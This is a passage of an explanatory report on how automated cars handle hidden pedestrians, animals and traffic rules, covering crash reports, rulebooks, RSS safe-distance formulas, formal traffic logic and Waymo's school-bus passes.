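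Before Waymo started driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Kusano and colleagues added simulations of pedestrians emerging from behind double-parked vehicles to their test of its driving system, including one who jumps from the back of a delivery truck. The full test had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist. The system met Waymo's criterion for both collisions and serious injuries, but they do not report separate results for hidden pedestrians. A test of caution would also need to include many scenes in which nobody emerges, and record how fast the car passed the obstacle and how much room it left.

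### Can recordings teach a car to slow down for nobody?

Almost every gap between parked cars is empty, but demonstrations can teach this kind of caution even when no child appears. Behavioural cloning copies the driver's speed whether or not slowing down turned out to be necessary, so thousands of recordings of careful people driving past empty gaps could teach a policy to slow down for gaps.

But the drivers may not be careful. Someone who has driven past the same queue every morning for years without seeing a child run out has little reason, from experience, not to go faster. A car trained on recordings of such drivers learns to drive just as confidently. Trained safety drivers would be better teachers, but only if their instructions cover hidden pedestrians and the recordings include what the drivers were responding to, such as the time of day.

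Reinforcement learning has the opposite problem, because the car learns to slow down only if a child sometimes steps out during training. If a simulator never hides anyone from the car, as in Sisask and colleagues' training for Tartu, slowing down only delays the reward for arriving. A developer can instead give the simulated car a realistic view and hide pedestrians behind obstacles, so that driving past too fast sometimes leads to a penalty.

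At realistic rates, a simulator would take too long to produce enough of these events, so the developer may have to make them more frequent. If a child steps out at one gap in 20 in the simulator but one in 100,000 on the road, the policy will learn to be far more cautious than the real odds alone would justify. The developer could correct for this by counting each such collision at 1/5,000 of its usual weight, or deliberately keep some of the extra caution. Either way, a person decides how much delay to accept for a child's safety, and the policy only learns to act on that decision.

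Human ratings may miss the problem too. In Xu and colleagues' dataset, raters score paths that begin only once the event is visible, so the ratings, like NIEON, cover only what happens after the car has chosen its approach speed. To teach caution, the rated paths would have to start several seconds earlier, and raters would have to view them without skipping ahead.

Even with good demonstrations, the usual measures of imitation are too coarse to show whether a policy has learned this. Suppose a careful driver passes the queue at 16 miles per hour and the policy plans to pass at 17. Over a three-second plan, the policy's average distance from the driver's path would be about 70 centimetres, which would count as a minor error in an open-loop test. In the Santa Monica calculation, that extra one mile per hour was enough to make the car hit the child instead of stopping in time.

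## How do automated cars treat animals?

Animals also run out from between parked cars, and a driver has two reasons to avoid them. The first is that hitting a large animal can kill the people in the car. A moose weighs several hundred kilograms and stands on long legs, so a car tends to knock the legs away and bring the body down on the windscreen. In the United States, collisions with animals kill about 200 people a year. The second reason is that the animal can suffer and may be somebody's pet. This is why a driver should avoid a cat, which weighs about 4 kilograms and puts nobody in the car at risk unless the driver swerves.

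Safety engineering has mostly dealt with the danger to people. Volvo designed its animal-braking function, Large Animal Detection, for species such as moose. Euro NCAP and IIHS test emergency braking with human dummies and vehicle targets, but not with animals. The philosopher Peter Singer and the researcher Yip Fai Tse complained in a 2022 paper, quoted in the No Kill Advocacy Center's *Waymo hits a dog*, that the only animals protected are those "large enough for a collision to cause serious damage to the car". That claim is too strong for 2026, because at least two companies now say they try to avoid pets.

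### Why animals are hard to detect

With the lens from the earlier example, a cat 25 centimetres high and 20 metres away appears about 12 pixels tall. That is about a quarter the height of the smallest people in Li, Sarro and colleagues' test of pedestrian detectors.

Animals also have no common outline. Even a single dog looks different when it runs, sits or curls up, and a network has few examples to learn from. The nuScenes dataset has 200,000 labels for adults but fewer than 800 for animals of all species. Its standard detection benchmark excludes animals, so a top score doesn't show that a detector can find a dog.

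A car can avoid some of this difficulty by detecting that something is in the road without identifying it. But roads contain many harmless objects, and a car that braked hard for every plastic bag would endanger the traffic behind it. If developers program the software to ignore small, still objects, the car may drive over a sleeping cat. Movement only partly helps to distinguish animals from objects, since bags blow about and frightened animals freeze. Animals are also hard to predict, because a squirrel may turn back halfway across and a deer may have others following it.

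Volvo's trouble with kangaroos shows how an assumption about movement can mislead a car. In 2017 its Australian technical manager, David Pickett, told the broadcaster ABC that a hopping kangaroo confused the system, which used the ground as a reference for distance. In a simple camera version of this calculation, the software assumes that the animal's feet are on the road and works out the distance from how far below the horizon they appear. For an animal at height *j* above the road, the estimate becomes

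$$d' = d \times \frac{c}{c-j}$$

where *d* is the true distance and *c* is the height of the camera. With a camera 1.4 metres up, a kangaroo 20 metres away and half a metre off the ground appears to be 31 metres away. When it lands, it suddenly appears to be at 20 again. Volvo had developed the function on large animals in Sweden, which do not hop, and was still adapting it for Australia. Radar and lidar measure distance directly, so they do not need this assumption.

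Darkness is especially a problem for cameras. Potter reports in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* that Tesla extended its Austin service from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. in October 2026. Musk said that the main obstacle to running later was pets, and that Tesla was "literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Nobody outside Tesla can check whether pets are the main obstacle. If they are, the restriction probably protects people too, because software that misses a grey kitten may also miss someone in dark clothes lying in the road. Lidar supplies its own light and does not depend on contrast, but Waymo's cars, which have lidar, have still hit animals at night.

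### Collisions with pets and wildlife

In late October 2025, a Waymo car killed KitKat, a cat that lived in a shop in San Francisco's Mission District. Waymo said the car had stopped to pick up passengers and that the cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away", according to Mission Local (2025). The company offered its sympathies and promised to donate to an animal rights organisation.

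Waymo's crash report gives a different impression. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-12070*, a copy of a record from NHTSA's database, matches the death in time and circumstances, though NHTSA removed the exact date and street. In the report, a cat walked up while the passengers were boarding and *sat* partly under the front right corner of the stopped car, and a pedestrian then approached. In December 2025, The New York Times described security footage of a woman crouching beside the car, apparently trying to coax the cat out, before the car drove away.

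A car's sensors, like a driver, have a poor view of the ground beneath the car, so better detection of cats in the road ahead would not necessarily have saved KitKat. The software would have had to remember that a cat had gone underneath and not come out. It could also have waited because a person was crouching by the front wheel, as most human drivers would. A local politician responded to KitKat's death by calling for a law to let voters decide whether robotaxis could operate in their area, KQED reports.

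On 30 November, another Waymo car hit a small dog a few kilometres away while carrying a family home. Waymo said the car had "made contact with a small, unleashed dog in the roadway", and KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco* reports that the dog was apparently hurt so badly that it had to be put down. Waymo told the passenger it was sending staff to find the owner and offer veterinary help, according to The Independent's *Waymo hits dog in San Francisco* (2025). A Waymo car had also killed a small dog in the city in May 2023. Guzman's *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’* (2023) reports that Waymo said the system had identified the dog but could not avoid it.

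Two cases from 2026 involved wild animals. In Austin, a self-driving Avride car killed a duck nesting near a lake. A resident said the car "didn't slow down or hesitate at all" and that the person in the driver's seat did not stop afterwards. Landymore (2026), in *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs*, reports that Avride denied the car had also run a stop sign, and kept its cars off the roads around the lake while it investigated. In May, a driverless Waymo car travelling at 48 miles per hour hit a deer that ran out just after 1 a.m. in Burlingame, California, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-15249*.

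In October 2024, a Tesla owner posted a video in which his car, with the driver-assistance system FSD switched on, hit a deer standing in its lane at night without visibly slowing and then drove on. The video is one owner's evidence, but the failure it shows should concern even engineers who care only about the people in the car.

Some of the less publicised collisions with animals also bear on the safety of children. In Austin in September 2025, a Waymo car travelling at 26 miles per hour hit an animal that came out from behind a parked vehicle on a narrow street (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11840*). Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11698* describes a similar collision in the same city at 16 miles per hour, and its *Report 30270-10957* describes one in Phoenix at 20. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 0.8 g, a car needs about 12 metres to stop from 26 miles per hour, so a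 child who stepped out closer than that would have been in as much danger as the animal. The first collision happened at 11:34 p.m., when there may be fewer children about, but animal strikes are still useful evidence of how fast cars pass gaps they can't see into.

### What US crash reports count

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report certain crashes. It defines a vulnerable road user as a person, so hitting an animal does not trigger the urgent report that hitting a pedestrian does. Other reporting requirements depend on the kind of system.

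| | Driverless or other ADS | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Animal strike that kills a person, sends someone to hospital or sets off an air bag | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Animal strike that only damages property | Monthly report | No report |
| Wild animal killed, no damage to property | Apparently no report | No report |

A pet counts as property, which is presumably why Waymo reports collisions with pets even when its car is undamaged. The reporting form has an "Animal" option for what the car hit, but its injury scale covers only people. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13270* (2025), which matches the San Francisco dog, mentions the animal's injuries in its description. But its injury field reads "Property Damage. No Injured Reported", so a search of that field for injuries would miss the dog.

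The No Kill Advocacy Center, a campaign group that cites public data, counts at least 14 animal collisions and five deaths for Waymo between mid-2021 and late 2025. There is no good figure for human drivers to compare this with, because few drivers report hitting a cat. The data also cannot settle disputes between companies. In October 2026, Musk called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" while promoting a Tesla update for detecting animals at night (Price, 2026, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars 'pet destroyers'*). Tesla must report pets hit by its robotaxis, but not those hit by the millions of customers' cars with driver assistance. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) also warns that the figures are not normalised for how far each fleet drives.

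### What drivers owe to animals

The UK Highway Code tells drivers to pass animals slowly, leave plenty of room, be ready to stop, and avoid sounding the horn or revving the engine. For horses, it advises passing at no more than 10 miles per hour and leaving at least 2 metres of space. These rules protect animals from fright as well as impact, and they protect riders, who might be thrown by a frightened horse. A car trained with a reward that penalises only collisions would not learn to follow these rules.

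British law also requires a driver to stop after a collision that injures a horse, cow, donkey, mule, sheep, pig, goat or dog. The list is based on the value of farm and working animals and leaves out cats, so it would not have covered KitKat. New York's equivalent law includes cats. A driverless car can comply with such a law only if it detects the collision, and hitting a cat may jolt the car no more than a pothole would.

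Driving instructors and insurers commonly advise people to brake firmly for a deer and stay in their lane, because drivers who swerve often hit another vehicle or a tree. This advice reflects a human limit, since a startled driver has no time to check the next lane. An automated car may already have detected that the lane is empty, and could then move over safely. However, a policy trained on recordings of startled drivers might learn to swerve without checking first.

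### How much should an animal count?

In 2017, the German government's Ethics Commission on automated driving gave human life the highest priority in unavoidable dangerous situations. Its seventh rule requires developers to program cars to accept harm to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person.

Most people seem to prefer saving humans over pets. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad and colleagues collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Participants saw a car with failed brakes and chose who should die. The preference for humans over pets was among the three strongest, along with those for saving more lives and saving the young, though it was weaker in a group of countries that included much of Latin America. But participants also spared dogs slightly more often than criminals, which is a good reason not to turn such votes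 directly into rules. The participants were volunteers playing an online game in which every choice led to certain death. A real car more often has to weigh the animal's very likely death against a small chance of injury to a person.

The German rule is unclear about such cases. Almost any braking carries *some* risk to people, so a car that gave human safety absolute priority would never brake for a cat. One alternative is to give the animal a finite weight. Let *q* be how much braking reduces the chance of killing the animal, *r* how much it raises the chance of injuring a person, and *K* how many times worse the injury would be. The car should brake if

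$$q > K r$$

With *q* = 0.9 and *K* = 1,000, the car would brake if the added risk of injury was below about 1 in 1,100. People will disagree about *K*, but a developer who uses the formula must at least state a value.

Singer and Tse want designers to count animals' interests in their own right. Singer has long argued that similar suffering deserves similar weight, whatever the species. A stray cat's pain therefore matters even if no owner grieves, though its death need not be as bad as a person's, because a person may have more to lose. The obvious objection is that a car that slowed for every animal that might be hidden beside the road would take much longer to get anywhere. On narrow streets, the delay may be small. Driving 200 metres at 16 miles per hour instead of 26 takes about 11 seconds longer, and the lower speed also protects any child who steps out.

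### A dog in front and a car behind

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 miles per hour when a dog runs out 20 metres ahead. With the same delay and braking as before, the car can stop in about 15.5 metres. But another car is following 10 metres behind, and its driver takes a second to react and brakes at 0.6 g. That driver would need a gap of about 17 metres to stop in time, so the second car hits the stopped car at about 21 miles per hour.

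The automated car could instead brake at just under 0.5 g, which would give the driver behind time to stop. It would then reach the dog at about 11 miles per hour, half a second later than without braking, and the dog might have moved by then. The German rule favours this gentler braking if the collision from behind would be likely to injure someone. With no car close behind, the case for braking fully is strong. A policy therefore needs to account for what is behind the car, which a forward-facing camera does not record.

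Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* counted 48 crashes in which another driver ran into the back of a Waymo, out of 78 serious crashes that the company reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. But in 24 of the 48, the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light, and only 13 were rear-end crashes into a moving Waymo. The figures do not show how often sudden braking caused the crash, let alone braking for an animal.

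When another car is following too closely, braking hard for a dog could hurt passengers in either car, who did not choose the gap. It may still seem unfair that the dog should be harmed because of how the driver behind is driving. The automated car can also act before any animal appears, by easing off gradually when someone follows too closely, as a careful driver does, so that a gentler stop will be enough if something runs out.

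## How can a driving norm be written into a learned system?

People can follow the advice "slow near a school at drop-off time" without further explanation. Before engineers can enforce it in software, somebody has to decide which streets count as near, when drop-off begins and ends, and how slowly to drive. The rule might, for example, limit the car to 15 miles per hour within 100 metres of the gate from 8:10 to 8:40 on school days. Engineers could put this rule in six places, with very different guarantees.

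| Where the rule enters | The school rule in that form | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Keep or add recordings of drivers who passed the gate at 15 mph or less | Nothing strictly, though the policy will probably slow in similar scenes |
| Reward | Deduct points for every second above 15 mph | Slowing pays during training, unless something else pays more |
| Hard constraint | Let the planner choose only among plans that stay at or below 15 mph | Every plan complies, if a compliant plan exists and the car knows it is in the zone |
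| Checker | Reject a finished plan that exceeds 15 mph | No plan that the checker recognises as too fast reaches the controls |
| Map label | Mark the street "school zone, 8:10 to 8:40" | The policy has the information but may not act on it |
| Written instruction | Tell a language-capable model to slow near schools at drop-off time | Nothing strictly, though it may also cover cases that nobody listed |

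A constraint and a checker can enforce the same limit. The constraint restricts the planner's options from the start, whereas the checker tests a plan after the policy has produced it. The checker therefore needs a fallback, such as gentle braking, for when it rejects a plan. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) names SafetyNet and InterFuser as systems that use handwritten rules to check or constrain a learned planner.

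### Testing data, constraints and labels on traffic signs

In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) compared several of these approaches in simulation. They placed 34 kinds of traffic sign on street layouts from Moscow and arranged each scene so that obeying the sign required a decision. For example, the shortest route might lead past a no-entry sign. A planner passed if it obeyed the sign and reached its destination.

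Eight ordinary planners passed between 2.9% and 9.0% of the time. They had no explicit information about the signs, and the scenes were designed to encourage rule-breaking, so these low rates are less damning than they seem.

The researchers then forced each planner to obey, for instance by making it brake hard before a stop line. With these constraints, the planners complied in 94.3% to 98.4% of drives. But some crashed or got lost afterwards, so they passed only 64.3% to 80.0% of the time.

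Successful drives by the constrained planners then became training data. After fine-tuning on these drives, PlanT-2, a planner that had learned by imitation, improved from 5.9% to 72.3% and violated the sign in only 3.4% of drives. A policy can therefore learn much of what a constraint enforces and then drive without the constraint. PlanT-2 did worse at crosswalks and roundabouts, where the right action depends on what other people are doing. It complied about 81% of the time there.

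The new data worked only when the signs were labelled by type. In a smaller test, Smirnova and colleagues left the signs in place but hid their types from the planner, and compliance fell from 90.3% to 28.9%. A real car would have to read the sign or find it on a map, which these tests did not include.

### The RSS formula for a safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a more general constraint, which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye designed for any automated car. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when they could harm others. They interpret it through five rules:

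1. Do not run into the back of another road user.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on right of way; others have to give it.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Prevent a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

They then turn the rules into formulas. For the first rule, the smallest safe gap between a car and the one in front is

$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{own}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{lead}}}\right]_+$$

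- *v*ᵣ is the speed of the rear car and *v*<sub>f</sub> the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the response time, the delay before the rear car brakes.
- *a*<sub>accel</sub> is the most that the rear car might accelerate during that delay.
- *a*<sub>own</sub> is the least braking that the rear car will then apply.
- *a*<sub>lead</sub> is the hardest braking to expect from the front car.
- The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

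The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before braking, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while it stops.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, or 13.9 metres per second. The rear car may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during its response time of 0.5 seconds, and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the front car brakes at 8. The first three terms are 6.9, 0.25 and 27.7 metres, and subtracting the fourth, 12.1 metres, gives a safe gap of about 23 metres. With a response time of one second, the gap is about 34 metres.

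When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must respond within time ρ and then brake by at least *a*<sub>own</sub> until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, if the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked proof that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel, but the proof does not cover sideways movement.

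### Who chooses the numbers?

The main criticism of RSS is that its safe distance depends heavily on parameters that somebody has to choose. The table varies the other assumptions in the first example, keeping both cars at 50 kilometres per hour and the response time at 0.5 seconds.

| Assumption (braking in m/s²) | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| Own braking 4, lead braking 8 | 23 m |
| Own braking 4, lead braking 6 | 19 m |
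| Own braking 6, lead braking 8 | 14 m |
| Own braking 6, lead braking 6 | 10 m |
| Own braking 4, lead car can stop instantly | 35 m |

A developer could assume that its own car has good brakes and the car in front will brake gently, follow at 10 metres, and still claim to satisfy the formula. If the car in front then braked at 8 m/s², the proof would no longer apply. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming harder braking ahead makes the model safer but the driving more defensive, and they want regulators to settle the values.

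Standard 2846, published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) in 2022, addresses part of this problem. It lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' foreseeable behaviour that a safety model must consider. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), these assumptions concern how road users move, and the standard covers pedestrians and cyclists as well as vehicles. Under the standard, a developer must consider that the car in front may brake, but still has to decide how hard to assume it will brake. A companion guide, Recommended Practice 3321 (IEEE, 2024), covers how to choose and validate such values. IEEE's working group warns that following the guide does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

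The Institute of Automated Mobility (IAM), a consortium in Arizona, says in *Naturalistic Driving Behavior* that it wants to take values from recordings of US drivers. Recordings are good evidence of how hard people brake, but they can't show how rare an event has to be before a car may ignore it, because that is a choice about acceptable risk. Similarly, *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

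### Ranking rules that conflict

Even with the numbers settled, a car sometimes cannot obey every rule at once. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe how the self-driving company nuTonomy handled this by ranking its rules. Each rule gives an outcome a score of zero if the car complies and a higher score the worse the violation. A speed rule, for example, could multiply the time spent above the limit by the most the car exceeded it, so a car that had to speed would do so as little as possible.

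To compare two plans under a full ranking, the software finds the highest-ranked rule on which their scores differ. It then chooses the plan with the lower score on that rule, whatever the plan's scores on lower-ranked rules.

Suppose a car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. The car's rules, from most to least important, are to avoid collisions, leave the cyclist enough room, avoid getting stuck, and stay on its own side of the line. In the table, 1 marks a violation.

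| Plan | Collision | Too close to cyclist | Stuck | Crosses line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the cyclist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line with the oncoming lane clear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The car crosses the line to overtake the cyclist because doing so breaks only the lowest-ranked rule. If an oncoming car would hit it, crossing scores a 1 for collision, so the car stays behind. If engineers swap the last two rules, the car stays behind the cyclist even when the oncoming lane is empty. Waymo's recalled cars, which could stop for a school bus and then drive on, in effect ranked progress above the duty to wait.

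Engineers can also write an exception into the rule. The UK Highway Code allows drivers to cross a solid line to pass a cyclist travelling at 10 miles per hour or less, if the road is clear. A line rule with this exception would give a lawful pass a score of zero, so the rule's rank would not matter in that case.

A rulebook can leave two rules unranked, as *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) does with the safety of property and the safety of animals. Censi and colleagues want public regulation to set the main priorities and developers to fill in the rest, with local rules added for each region. They also suggest learning some quantities from local driving, such as how much room to leave around an obstacle. They argue that this is safe because the rules against collisions still rank highest. But if local drivers pass cyclists too closely,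 the car will learn to leave less room for a cyclist to wobble, even though none of its plans involves a collision.

A strict ranking can also give strange results when the difference in harm is large. In another example, Censi and colleagues rank avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those that others cause. A car that followed this ranking literally would accept a severe crash caused by someone else to avoid causing a slight one itself.

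### Do people agree with the ranking?

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, tested a rulebook against human judgement at Motional, another self-driving company. Experts ranked 14 rules and put avoiding collisions with vulnerable road users first. Sixty-five people with driving experience in North America then watched pairs of simulated drives through the same scene and picked the more reasonable drive in each pair. They gave 40,560 verdicts on 1,682 pairs, covering 92 scenes.

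The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to work out from the verdicts which drive the crowd preferred in each pair. The rulebook could not rank the drives in 118 of the pairs, and it agreed with the crowd on 78.9% of the others. The median annotator agreed with the crowd 84.1% of the time. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 82.3% after training on the verdicts. The rulebook did quite well, given that the experts had not seen any of the verdicts when they wrote their ranking.

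The random forest also made a mistake that the rulebook's ranking prevents. In one scene, the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle. Of 34 annotators, 29 preferred the collision with the vehicle, and the rulebook also ranked it as better. The random forest rated hitting the pedestrian as better, so training it on people's preferences did not ensure that it learned the most important one.

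The strict ranking failed in a different scene. The car could either pass much too close to a vehicle on its right or stray slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 annotators preferred straying. Under the rulebook, the close pass was better, because driving on the correct side ranks above clearance and even a small violation of the higher rule outweighs a large violation of the lower one. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher rule if they fall below a threshold learned from data.

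The verdicts also exposed a weakness in the rule for leaving room around pedestrians in the road. In another pair, 33 of 34 annotators chose the drive that scored worse on this rule. The drive they rejected was much faster, and the rule gave too little weight to speed. A school rule that measured only the distance to each child would have the same fault.

These results come from sunny simulated streets without cyclists, traffic lights or stop signs, where other road users did not react to the car. Annotators also found it hard to judge speed from the videos. Ranking many more rules by hand would be laborious, since 14 rules make 91 pairs and 50 would make 1,225. *ScenicRules* (2026) adds that different situations call for different rankings. It describes an algorithm that swaps groups of rules until the ranking best fits people's choices. This is a kind of preference learning, and engineers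 can still read the ranking it produces.

### Traffic law as logic

Software can only score a rule that someone has stated precisely. Many researchers use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. In this language, the school limit becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{school zone} \wedge \text{drop-off}) \rightarrow v \le 15\big)$$

where **G** means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", → means "if so, then", and *v* is the speed in miles per hour. Linear temporal logic, the basic version, can express the order of events but not how long they take, as *TR2MTL* (2024) explains. Metric temporal logic adds time limits:

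$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{child at kerb} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\; v \le 15\big)$$

A driving norm can be written as a formula, such as "whenever a child is at the kerb, the car's speed must be 15 or less at some moment within the next two seconds." A program can then check a plan or a recorded drive against it. However, a car that slowed to 15 and immediately sped up again could satisfy this rule, so the formula would also need to include how long the car must stay slow.

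Researchers have manually translated parts of German and international traffic law, including rules for junctions, motorways and overtaking, into formal logic. *TR2MTL* uses a language model to automate the translation. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes combining the translated rules to find conflicts between them, ideally before a car encounters one on the road.

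Words such as "reasonable" are much harder to translate into a formula. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020), which formalises rules for dual carriageways, describes traffic rules as fuzzy and not well defined. A formula must specify in advance what counts as reasonable in every situation, whereas a court can decide afterwards whether 17 miles per hour was reasonable beside a particular queue. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the meaning of care also follows social norms, which change over time and which courts gradually clarify.

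Engineers can replace "reasonable" with a number, such as a limit of 15 miles per hour when passing, but the car will then follow that number even when the number is wrong for the situation. If a child is chasing a ball towards the road, a car that passes at exactly 15 miles per hour has obeyed the limit without taking reasonable care.

### Rewarding a policy for following the Highway Code

Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, used formal rules as a reward. They trained a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in images and text and outputs driving commands. It first learned to imitate an automatic driver in the CARLA simulator. The researchers then translated parts of the UK Highway Code on speed, following distance and priority for vulnerable road users into logic,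 and continued the training as follows:

1. The model proposed four actions for each scene.
2. Software predicted how each action would change the car's movement.
3. For each rule that applied, an action scored +1 if it complied and −1 if it did not.
4. The reward was the average of these scores plus a small bonus for each rule satisfied, minus the squared difference from the automatic driver's action.

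The best version reduced violations from 7.07% of checks after imitation alone to 2.41%. The improvement was much larger in scenes where the model had to give way to a pedestrian or child, where the rule reward raised compliance from 0% to 100%. The automatic driver reacted to red lights and obstacles ahead, so it may never have demonstrated slowing for someone waiting to cross. Compliance with the speed rule on icy roads also rose, from 43.6% to 100%, but compliance with the following-distance rule rose by only a few percentage points.

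These figures are weaker evidence of safe driving than they look. The check for giving way requires the car to start slowing, not to stop. Dagda and colleagues also used the same rules for the reward and the test. The model never drove in the test, which compared its planned actions with about 3,600 recorded images.

The reward does not make any rule binding either. When all three rules apply, breaking one lowers the reward by about 0.68 points. If the automatic driver's throttle was at 0.9 and a rule required zero, complying would deduct 0.9² = 0.81 points for departing from the demonstration, so the model would score higher by breaking the rule.

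Violation rates also depend on what researchers count. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) divides the time in violation by the length of the whole drive, including the time when the rule did not apply. By this measure, a car that took 20 seconds to pass a school during a ten-minute drive, speeding for all 20 seconds, would be 96.7% compliant with the school rule. The measure is suitable for comparing two planners on the same scenes, as the paper does, but not for measuring how safely a car drives.

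### Language models that look up the law

Traffic law varies from place to place and changes often. *MILD* (2026) warns that storing the rules only in a network's parameters would make a system brittle and expensive to maintain. Its design keeps the rules in a separate store with version numbers, and software retrieves those that apply to the car's location and situation. If a school changes its hours, someone can edit the text without retraining the network.

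*Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025) describes similar systems. One, LLaDA, uses a language model to adapt driving to local laws and customs. Another searches regional traffic documents and uses a language model to check manoeuvres against them. According to *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), that system's database includes court precedents as well as laws and manuals. Precedents could help in interpreting words like "reasonable", since they record how courts have applied those words.

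But the model has to find the right rule and understand what it requires. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested whether language models could work out from a description of a scene what the law requires a car to do. Without examples or other help, a model scored 0.234 out of 1 for mandatory behaviour. The score is a crude measure of correctness because it is based on how many words the answer shares with a reference answer. A correct answer in different words loses points, while "must stop" and "must not stop" share most of their words. The test also involved no driving, so the score is not a violation rate.

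The model made errors such as basing its answer mainly on the word "freeway" when a scene included a three-lane freeway and a solid white line. Simple retrieval also worked poorly because scene descriptions and legal texts use different language. A scene description might list five stationary vehicles and two small pedestrians at 8:25, while the law refers to a school zone "when children are present".

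*MILD* also checks each decision against the rules it retrieved, so an auditor can see which rules the system used. But if the search doesn't retrieve the school rule, the system won't check the decision against it.

### What a checker cannot repair

A checker compares a plan with what the car has detected, so a plan to pass the school at 15 miles per hour looks safe if the sensors have missed a child in the road. Suppose a car fails to detect one child in 1,000 and makes a bad plan for one in 100 of those it detects. It goes wrong for about 1.1% of children. A perfect checker would catch every bad plan, but the car would still go wrong for the 0.1% it failed to detect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately from planning errors for this reason, and propose that at least two independent subsystems should be able to detect any object.

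A checker that relies on a map is also limited by what the map contains. In Santa Monica, a checker that enforced only posted speed limits would have allowed the Waymo car's speed of 17 miles per hour, because the car had just left the 15-mile-per-hour zone.

Wrong predictions cause a similar problem. If the checker accepts a plan because a child will probably stay on the kerb, it won't protect her if she runs into the road. It could instead test the plan against everywhere she might go, but then it may reject every speed fast enough to be useful, as in the example of the hidden child, where a car would have to pass at 1.2 miles per hour.

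A veto can also come too late. If a child steps out a few metres ahead, a checker can reject the plan to continue, but braking may not prevent the collision. The checker therefore also has to limit the car's speed beforehand.

Frequent vetoes can also cause covariate shift. If the policy learned from people who passed the school at 25 miles per hour and the checker holds it to 15, the policy may repeatedly command a higher speed, and the car may lurch each time the checker brakes. Developers can reduce this by training the policy with the checker on, so that it learns to plan at 15.

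## Why did robotaxis pass stopped school buses?

In every US state, drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus, is extended, and they must stay stopped until the signals end. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, explains that the rule covers traffic in both directions on a two-lane road without a median, while states differ on wider or divided roads. Few driving norms are as precise, because the signals alone require a driver to stop, whether or not a child seems about to cross. Even so, by the end of January 2026 the school districts of Austin and Atlanta had recorded 33 illegal passes by Waymo's driverless cars, 24 of them in Austin.

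### From an Atlanta video to a recall

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car approached the right side of a stopped school bus in Atlanta from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and drove away along the bus's left side, past the extended stop arm. A local station, WXIA-TV, broadcast a video of the incident, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

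Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children (NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*). Hidden signals could explain why the software did not apply the rule. But a school bus letting students out is a good reason to wait, even if its lights aren't visible.

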